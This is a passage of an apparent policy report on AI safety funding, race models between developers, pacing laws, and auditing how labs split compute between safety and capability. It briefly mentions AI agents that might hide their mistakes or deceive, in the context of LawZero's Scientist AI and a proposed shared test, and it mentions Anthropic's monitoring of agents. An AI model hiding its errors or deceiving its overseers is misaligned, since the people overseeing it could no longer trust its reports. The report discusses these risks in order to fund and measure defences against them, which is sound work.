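Even the figure of 300 is rough. A keyword search misses AI contracts that don't use the search terms and counts some in which AI is a minor feature. Some of the defense contracts may pay for testing, and CAISI isn't the only federal body that supports safety research. The Brookings counts are also inconsistent, with no explanation. The 2024 analysis has 657 Defense Department contracts, but that year's data has only 489 contracts from all agencies. These problems are far too small to explain the gap, but a big gap doesn't by itself show that CAISI is too small. Its job is to test a few dozen models, and $10 million could be enough for that if the models were simple and the developers cooperative.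 It's hard to see how it could be enough for frontier models when one nonprofit, Epoch AI, is getting more than twice as much each year from one donor.

### The Institute for Progress recommendations

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues describe how the US government could prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Two of their seven areas bear directly on public budgets. One is state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI research. The other is resilience, where they recommend speeding up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI.

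Fist and colleagues aren't sure that automated research will be dangerous, or that slowing it would do more good than harm. They therefore recommend only measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives. For example, being able to restore records quickly also helps a hospital after an ordinary disk fault. Their measures must also target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI, disadvantaging careful developers and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

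They argue that waiting is also risky. An unprepared government won't be able to control the pace of AI research if it needs to, and public anger after a disruption could push it into badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

The case for state capacity looks strongest where the government is about to receive information it can't yet use. One bill that Fist and colleagues discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The department would need staff who understand those reports well enough to act on them, possibly over a weekend. The low-regret test can rule out wasteful programs, but a government with a fixed budget would still have to choose among the many worthwhile ones that pass.

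### One grant, from call to result

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, won an Alignment Project grant to develop Scientist AI, a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The checking part also learns to act on its own as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive.

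The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project's call for proposals on July 30, 2025, and gave researchers six weeks to send in an outline. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it planned to pick a shortlist within a week, help those teams improve their proposals for four weeks, and notify the winners between November 5 and 19. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and announced the 60 winners in February 2026. That was about three months after it had planned to notify them, although it may have told them privately before the announcement.

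The award took nearly seven months, so if LawZero then needs a year to produce its first findings, they will appear about 19 months after the call. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's abilities in software development double every seven months. At that rate, the models available by then would be more than six times as capable at software development as those in use when LawZero applied. A slow grant is fine for mathematics that should hold for any model, but tests of a particular model's weaknesses could easily be out of date.

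The timetable also affects unsuccessful applicants. In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university team can usually wait a year for funding, but a new nonprofit may have to lay off staff.

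Some other funding has been slower, and some much faster. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025, about a year after the calls for proposals. The fund's original administrator had closed in the meantime, which probably added to the delay. SFF's full rounds take six to eight months, but it also makes small early grants that most recipients get within a month of approval. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and as a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, he was unusually easy to check. Moving that fast would be riskier with an unknown team, but a funder can limit the risk by initially funding only three months of work.

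### Whether the field can use the money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend before results get much worse. Coefficient Giving has tested this more than anyone, and it reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its own main constraint is staff time.

It has responded partly by making larger grants. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also encourages its strongest recipients to budget for more compute and higher salaries so they can compete for staff.

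If salaries rise, a bigger budget may buy less extra work than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year on 40 researchers who cost $250,000 each. If a donor doubles its budget but the cost of each researcher rises to $375,000, it can employ 53, about a third more. The raises have some value if they keep people from leaving for capability work, but a donor who looks only at total giving would overestimate how much the field had grown. Compute is easier to expand because buying more chips doesn't increase the cost of those already bought.

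Coefficient Giving responds to worries about growing too fast by arguing that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organizations to be ready to use it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had planned to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but found $34 million of grants it liked, which is some evidence of room to grow. It then published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of additional grants for other donors to consider.

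But these are opinions funders formed about proposals before anyone did the work. Comparing what similar teams produced before and after large budget increases would give better evidence. Epoch AI would be a good case to watch, since it is roughly tripling its capacity and its output is public.

### A few donors with similar investments

Based on the funder bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the 2025 money the bulletin lists. That share falls to about 56% in the bulletin's estimates for 2026, as other donors expand. Both percentages are approximate because some money passes through two funders and the bulletin counts it twice.

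An organization with several donors can still depend on a small circle of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. FAR.AI also receives money from the AI Safety Fund, to which Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both contribute. If those donors all overlook the same area of research, people working in it have few other places to apply.

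The donors' wealth is also connected through investments in AI. Tallinn led the $124 million investment round that Anthropic announced in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. The bulletin forecasts that the center, now called Macroscopic, will give $100 million in 2026. These investors may since have sold or given away some of their shares, but a collapse in the value of AI companies could still shrink several safety budgets at once. It could also shrink capability investment, so the harm would depend on which of the two fell further.

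SFF and Coefficient Giving are both trying to attract other donors. SFF uses matching pledges, and recipients that accept them score better in its process. But part of a matched award depends on other people giving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, could count on only $215,000 of its $1.6 million award. Defenders of concentrated giving can also point to its speed, since a fund that had to consult many donors would struggle to approve $10 million in 12 days.

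### Money from the companies under study

The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the stake's value fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.67 billion, more than the total of all the grants it approved in those eight months of 2026. It could easily lose that much if a grant recipient's findings led OpenAI to delay a model.

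The Foundation's board also oversees the company, so it could act on such findings in a way no other donor can. In September 2026 the board added Paul Christiano, whose account of correlated automation failure is one of the best-known warnings about AI. His appointment makes it more likely that someone on the board will take bad news seriously, but outsiders still cannot make the board act on it.

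OpenAI (the company, not its Foundation) responds to the concern by giving up control over who gets the money. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes it as saying that its donation to the Alignment Project doesn't "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. The dates support this for the first round, because applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its gift. But later applicants will know who the donors are, and some may avoid topics that could embarrass those donors.

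A company can also give up control over the conclusions of the research it funds. OpenAI has pledged $2 million for research on AI and children, under terms that have the research teams draw their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Researchers would be better protected if the company paid several years in advance, because it couldn't then punish an unwelcome finding by refusing to renew.

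An independent administrator can also help, but that protection can easily be lost, as it was at the AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund, and its founding members are four of the companies that the research concerns.

### Grants, prizes, credits and purchase promises

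Grants pay people before they do the work. They suit new organizations without savings and basic research, where nobody can say in advance exactly what success would look like. The funder bears the loss if the work fails.

A prize pays only for success, so it suits a problem where anyone can check the answer and many teams might find it. The British government's October 2026 package includes a £15 million prize for AI-based solutions to public policy problems, mainly in health care, according to UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*. A prize has to be large enough to make up for the risk of losing. A team that needs $2 million to compete and has a one-in-four chance of winning breaks even on average only if the prize is at least $8 million, and it has to find the $2 million first. Prizes therefore favor companies and well-funded universities over small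 nonprofits.

Compute credits let researchers use a company's chips or models without paying. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This probably costs the companies less than £200 million, because the price of using a model is normally higher than the cost of running it. Credits suit a team that has staff and a plan but can't afford the computing. They can't pay salaries, and they tie the work to the donor's products. A team investigating the donor's models would do better with cash, since the donor could cut off its credits halfway through.

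In an advance purchase promise, a buyer agrees to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. This suits tools that companies know how to build but aren't sure anyone will buy. For example, a health ministry could promise to buy 500 licenses at £40,000 each for software that restores a hospital's records within four hours in a surprise test. A company could borrow against that £20 million, and the ministry would pay nothing if no product passed. Such promises work badly for alignment research because nobody has a test that would show that a very capable model is safe, and a buyer relying on a poor test would pay for products that pass without being safe.

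Britain already has a related scheme, a £180 million program that makes the government an early customer for AI start-ups. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts, one for running AI across the armed forces' systems and one for cheaper computing. Both are mainly capability investment. The government could use the same kind of contract to buy recovery tools, starting with tools for hospitals and benefits offices that can't keep working for long when their systems fail.

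## Requiring developers to pay for safety

Grants and purchase promises can pay for safety work but can't make developers do it. Even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to do too little. If it holds a model back for a month of testing, it loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers for good, while its rivals and the public share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that no company wants to slow down first, even if all agree that slowing down would be safer. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

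A government can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same requirement on every developer. But some requirements make firms spend more without making a disaster much less likely.

### A race between two firms

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that each buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Performance raises a firm's chance of winning the market, and safety lowers its chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. The safety tax is the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one.

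This example uses their equations with invented numbers. Two firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Each spends P on compute for performance and S on compute for safety.

- A firm's performance is √P, and its chance of winning is its share of the two firms' combined performance.
- The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are 18 × √S/√P to 1. Performance is in the denominator because a more capable system is harder to make safe.
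- Its expected profit is $100 billion, multiplied by the chance that neither firm causes a disaster and by its own chance of winning, minus P and S.

The firms are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Here, each spends $8.1 billion on performance and $2.0 billion on safety, so safety gets 20% of its compute. Each firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are then 18 × ½, or 9 to 1, which means it has a 10% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is 19%.

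| Share of compute for safety | Chance of a disaster | Expected profit of the first firm | Expected profit of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms 20% | 19.0% | $30.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
| First firm a third, second firm 20% | 16.6% | $29.7 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Both firms a third | 14.0% | $32.9 billion | $32.9 billion |

(Each firm spends $10.1 billion in total in every row.)

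If only one firm raises its safety share from 20% to a third, it loses $0.7 billion and its rival gains $3.1 billion. If both raise it, each gains $2.5 billion, but either could then gain another $0.6 billion by going back to 20%. A voluntary agreement would therefore be fragile, while a law requiring a one-third share would leave both firms richer and everyone safer.

The example makes the law look somewhat better than it is. In the example, the prize stays the same size however good the products are, so spending on performance only decides who wins it. In reality, customers also benefit from better models, and they lose some of that benefit when a rule slows improvement.

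*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that includes how much competitors dislike one another. A firm that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster has little reason to be careful when it is behind. Fear of a disaster doesn't necessarily slow a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor equally, whoever deployed the dangerous system. However large the harm, it then cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy.

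### What the 2026 race models add

More competitors can make the problem worse. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed earlier that year that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

Gan's race model covers the same period of AI progress as his work on compute. In it, three competing labs complete that period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a rule that bound all three and maximized their combined payoff. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the labs race, and the common rule reduces this to 4.1%.

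The labs race mostly because they fear losing to one another. Gan adds up the monthly danger from all three labs into a total hazard, which is about 1.39 in the race, equivalent to the 75% chance of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower that total by 0.083. A lab that only wanted its money sooner and ignored the danger its speed creates for the others would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. Competition for the prize has to explain the gap between these two figures. Depending on the assumed risk, Gan attributes 44% to 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating to that competition.

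If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

The model isn't evidence that real labs are racing this hard, because Gan set the strength of competition to produce that speed. The common rule is also extreme. His formula for arrival dates implies that a 69-month schedule leaves capability research about 0.06% of compute, compared with half in the race. That is close to banning new capability research for nearly six years, although growing computing power makes even that small share useful by the end.

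### Six ways to make developers pay

| Instrument | Who pays | What it rewards | How a firm can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The firm at fault, after the harm | Avoiding harm that victims could prove in court | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Every insured firm, through premiums | Precautions that lower the premium | Choose an insurer that asks few questions |
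| Levy on chips or compute | Every buyer of compute | Using less compute, whether for capability or safety | Move the computing abroad |
| Required audits | Usually the firm under audit | Passing the auditor's checks | Prepare for the checks and little else |
| License to train | The applicant, in fees and delay | Showing that a model is safe before building it | Stay just below the size that needs a license |
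| Minimum safety share | The firm, in lost research or sales | Spending on anything that counts as safety | Relabel other work |

One advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know which precautions work best. It can also protect people who aren't the developer's customers, such as an applicant whom a benefits agency's model wrongly rejects. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that the United States needs no new law for this, because its common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, already applies to AI.

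Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a disaster in the two-firm example would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people, and courts would split the bill equally. If each firm could pay its $500 billion, each would put about 73% of its compute into safety, and the chance of a disaster would be 6.5%. If each could pay only $50 billion, each would put in about 31%, and the chance would be 14.8%. Raising the damage to $10 trillion would then change neither figure, because a bankrupt firm would still pay $50 billion. Liability would also fail after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

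Compulsory insurance can make developers pay for more of the damage they risk causing. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but a firm with only $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $5 billion a year, and could take $2.5 billion off the premium if the firm halved the chance of disaster. The firm would then pay for carelessness every year, rather than only after a disaster. But insurers can also go bankrupt, so they would probably cover a much smaller sum, and they have no long record of AI disasters to help them set premiums.

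A levy on compute is easier to collect because officials can detect and count compute, and very few companies make the advanced chips (Sastry and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). But a levy also raises the price of safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, raising the price of compute for two identical firms improves safety only when θ (theta) is greater than α/β. Here θ is how strongly performance reduces safety, and α and β are how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with compute.

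The two-firm example is on the boundary, with θ at 1 and both α and β at ½. A levy that doubled the price of compute would halve the amount the firms bought for both safety and capability, but leave the chance of a disaster at 19%. The same levy would lower that chance to about 16.5% if θ were 2, and raise it to about 21% if θ were ½. There is little research on which of these values describes frontier models.

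The money raised by a levy could be more useful than the higher price it creates. For example, a levy of $6 million on each of five developers could pay for a $30 million shared test of whether agents hide their mistakes. If the test saved each developer $10 million, each would gain $4 million after paying the levy.

Audits and licenses depend on officials or auditors recognizing an unsafe model. In his reply to Amodei's second pacing essay, thezvi supports required risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it follows in practice. A license lets an agency stop a company before it trains a model, but also gives officials the most power to favor one company over another.

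### What was law by December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is less than the $2.6 billion that a six-week delay might cost the company in one quarter, so a fine alone might not persuade it to wait.

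In the United States, states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Illinois's SB 315 also requires them to undergo audits, starting in 2028.

The main federal measure is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop new models. Gan concludes that its audits could lower risk by improving safety work but wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

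### What Amodei and Congress propose

In his November essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to five principles for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes what each would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also report serious incidents publicly.
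2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed independent organization would test models, and the regulator could block a dangerous one.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do at some banks.
4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would get narrow exceptions.
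5. **Pacing.** The law would either limit the compute that companies use for capability research, or forbid them to train and deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach, with an agency setting the levels.

He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the law. In Gan's terms, the first three principles mostly improve safety work, while the last two change how much a developer gains by hurrying.

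OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a movable limit on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove it had controlled the risks of one level of capability before going on to the next. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The FRONTIER Act, one of several bills before Congress, would give the government an emergency power to shut systems down and would require licenses from developers above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. He mainly objects that it would permanently prevent states from acting, even if the responsible federal official chose not to enforce it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much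 further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Fist and colleagues suggest that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous. Only if companies crossed that threshold would the government give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. This works only if officials notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

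### Required shares of compute

The most detailed proposal for a minimum share is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. These percentages apply to all of a company's compute, while the one-third proposal applies to research budgets.

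At first, customers would get more compute than they do now. If a developer had been giving them 45% of its compute, as in Gan's model, raising this to 70% would improve their services by about a quarter. But they would later have to wait longer for better models. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% lengthens the 18-month period to about 33 months.

The delay would be shorter if safety research also improved capability a lot. AI Futures Project assumes that it would help capability as much as another 5% of compute. That shortens the period to about 28 months and removes a third of the delay.

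The group offers three other options:

- The government could temporarily require companies to use all their compute for customers, which would stop frontier training.
- It could let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. This would slow them most if models were improving fast.
- It could cap the risk that each company creates, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

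AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if somebody can run it well, because it would let a company go faster whenever it found a safe way to. But 1% a month is an enormous risk. Three companies at the cap would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains that a required safety share fixes the schedule and lets the risk depend on how well safety research works, whereas a risk cap fixes the risk and lets the schedule slip. It may be impossible to guarantee both the schedule and the risk level. In his main scenario, safety research must make the last model 57 times less dangerous to meet a cap of about 1%, which takes at least 17.2 months with all compute spent on safety. If competition from rivals limits the total time to 30 months, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline unless safety research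 is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

A regulator also has to be able to observe what it regulates. A required share regulates how companies use their compute, while a cap regulates the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

### How an auditor could check a share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method for checking how a developer divides its compute.

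1. **Log every job.** The company records how many chip-hours each job used, on which kind of chip, when, and for whom. For research jobs, it also keeps the code and data. For customers' requests, it keeps the transcripts unless it has promised not to store them, and notes whether it later trains on them.
2. **Weight the chips.** The company converts all chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.
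3. **Classify the work.** AI systems and people sort the jobs. Anything that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That includes generating training data, and running models inside the company to help with such work.
4. **Estimate idle compute.** Spare chips, broken ones and new racks not yet in use get their own category.
5. **Publish the result.** The company might do this every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
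6. **Audit it.** An outside auditor verifies the published figures.

Without the second step, a company could meet its quota with old hardware. Suppose it runs safety research for 2,000 chip-hours on old chips and everything else for 8,000 chip-hours on new chips that are four times as powerful. Safety gets 20% of the chip-hours but only 5.9% of the computing.

In an example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, a company under no limits uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers whose requests the company then trains on, so it also counts towards capability. Screening for misuse takes 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

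Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method could enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. That estimate comes from reasoning about possible attacks, not from auditing a real company, and it assumes that companies adopt safeguards beyond the basic method. Dean and Larsen single out two forms of cheating, hiding work on outside computers and misclassifying capability research. They recommend that companies explicitly deny doing either in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements, such as a financial filing.

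An error of that size matters more for a small limit than for a large one. Suppose a company reports that 5% of its compute goes to capability research, but the true figure is six percentage points higher, at 11%. By Gan's formula, the company would get through the 18-month period in about 27 months instead of 33. It could undo more than a third of the slowdown without exceeding the expected error. An auditor checking that a company devotes at least a quarter of its compute to safety could tolerate the same error much more easily.

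### Making relabeled research less profitable

Even an honest auditor could find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgments by requiring companies to publish everything they do with the safety share of their compute, including the code. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. Companies could also donate the compute to outside nonprofits.

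Requiring companies to publish their safety research would make some of it worse. To study its newest model, a company may need code that reveals how it built the model, which it won't want to publish. The proposal therefore allows auditor-approved exceptions and starts with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability. The government would raise the share to 25% only after seeing that the work mostly improved safety. Even then, publication would discourage capability research disguised as safety work more than it would discourage cheap, useless safety projects.

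### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics suspect that developers ask for regulation to keep out competitors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones at the time. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, also quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

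One reply is to exempt small companies. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public.

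A law could also be more open than an agreement among developers to slow down. Such an agreement might break US antitrust law by restricting output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A law can set the same limit without letting the companies it restricts decide the terms.

The criticism still has some force, because in some of the race models a dominant firm makes everyone safer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can therefore be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A government that gave one developer the large subsidy would have to trust that company with both the technology and the market.

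Gan finds that the race would also end if every lab published its capability research at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, some labs would delay or withhold their findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published.

### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A law that slowed American companies by a year or more would seem to give up that lead.

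The usual reply is that China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones and copy methods that already work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. The article concludes that limits on American compute or AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. American companies also have about 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours.

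AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The group's own compute shares would use up most or all of that year. By Gan's formula, they would delay the end of the 18-month period by about 10 months with the assumed spillover, and 15 without it. The group says the United States could speed up again if China got too close. That would protect the lead, but it would also remove the limit near the end, when the group thinks going slowly matters most.

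An agreement with China would avoid this, but it would be harder to enforce. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. From outside, a data center training a new model looks just like one answering questions. Under an American law, auditors can work inside the companies, so they don't have to rely on what is visible from outside.

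Going faster may not preserve America's lead either. AI Futures Project thinks that American companies couldn't currently stop a determined government from stealing their models, so China might get each new model soon after it was built. If the companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they could end up further ahead.

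## Checking whether safety effort keeps pace with capability

An auditor may be able to confirm that a developer used 6% of its research compute for safety last month. To learn whether safety effort is keeping pace, the auditor needs at least two readings and some evidence of what the work achieved. Anyone who wants to check can follow four steps:

1. Write down what counts as safety, including awkward cases such as screening customers' requests for misuse or protecting a model from theft.
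2. Name the total, such as the developer's research compute, all its compute, or the world's spending on data centers.
3. Count both in the same way at two dates.
4. Find out whether results improved between those dates, for example whether staff noticed failures sooner.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute in January and uses 6 of them for safety. A year later it has 300 units and uses 15 for safety. The developer can truthfully announce that its safety effort has grown two and a half times, even though its other research has roughly tripled and safety's share has fallen from 6% to 5%. If it also starts counting 9 units of security work, a category it left out in January, it can report a share of 8%, and safety's share will appear to have risen.

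Safety's share of research compute can also rise without any extra safety work. If a developer uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, then pauses a 50-unit training run and gives those chips to customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 12%. A checker therefore needs the quantities as well as the percentages.

### Why published ratios differ so much

Capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips, is an easy total to use because big companies publish it. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, much of it for AI data centers.

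Suppose a developer spends $16 billion a year on compute. It spends $6 billion of that on research, including $360 million, or 6% of the research compute, on safety.

| Total | Amount per year | Safety share | Other spending per dollar of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's research compute | $6 billion | 6% | $16 |
| All the developer's compute | $16 billion | 2.3% | $43 |
| Capital spending at the four companies | $725 billion | 0.05% | $2,000 |

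The safety work is the same in every row, but the last ratio is almost 130 times the first. The last ratio is misleading because it compares one company's safety work with four companies' construction. Published ratios can easily contain the same mismatch, because capital spending is public and most developers don't disclose their internal safety spending.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, compares annual safety spending of $700 million to $1.25 billion with more than $100 billion of investment in capabilities, and puts the ratio of capabilities to safety at roughly 100 or 150 to 1. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts it between 200 to 1 and 1,200 to 1, and acknowledges that the answer depends on how you count. Neither is a strong source, but the table would lead you to expect this spread.

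Some people quote ratios of capability to safety spending as high as 10,000 to 1. On a total of $725 billion, that would mean about $73 million for safety, less than half the grant that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution in 2026. To get such a ratio today, you would have to define safety very narrowly or compare an old safety figure with a new capital spending figure.

Capital spending also overstates investment in capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and social media posts or to serve other cloud customers. Data centers last for years, and if the $725 billion is spread over five years of use, it comes to $145 billion a year and every ratio based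 on it falls by four fifths. Part of the money also pays for safety, because safety researchers run their experiments in the same data centers.

Capital spending is still a reasonable guide to how fast the industry is growing, but a single ratio based on it does not measure how much companies care about safety.

### Anthropic's reading for one week in July

The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. It covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee agents, and where compute goes. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work used 6% of the company's AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20. This work included alignment, test evaluations, and interpretability, the study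 of what happens inside a model. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety projects.

Anthropic considers these figures conservative. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. This is stricter than splitting such work evenly between the two categories, but looser than the method Dean and Larsen propose, which treats work with any capability benefit as capability research. If Anthropic had used their method, it could well have reported less than 6%.

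Some press reports got the figures wrong. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic measured its monitoring of agents separately. The difference matters because a company with ten times as many agents needs roughly ten times as much monitoring, and could use all its safety computing on that without learning how to build a safer model.

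EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) made a different mistake, treating the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. The 12% is the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, and it doesn't show how much compute AI-driven research used overall. For example, if agents directed 20% of research compute, their safety projects would have used 2.4% of the total. Safety projects directed by people would have used the remaining 3.6% of the total, or 4.5% of the compute people controlled.

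People may still direct the largest training runs, which use huge amounts of compute and count as capability work. Safety experiments are often smaller and may be easier to hand to an AI agent. This division of work would not show that agents give safety a higher priority than people do.

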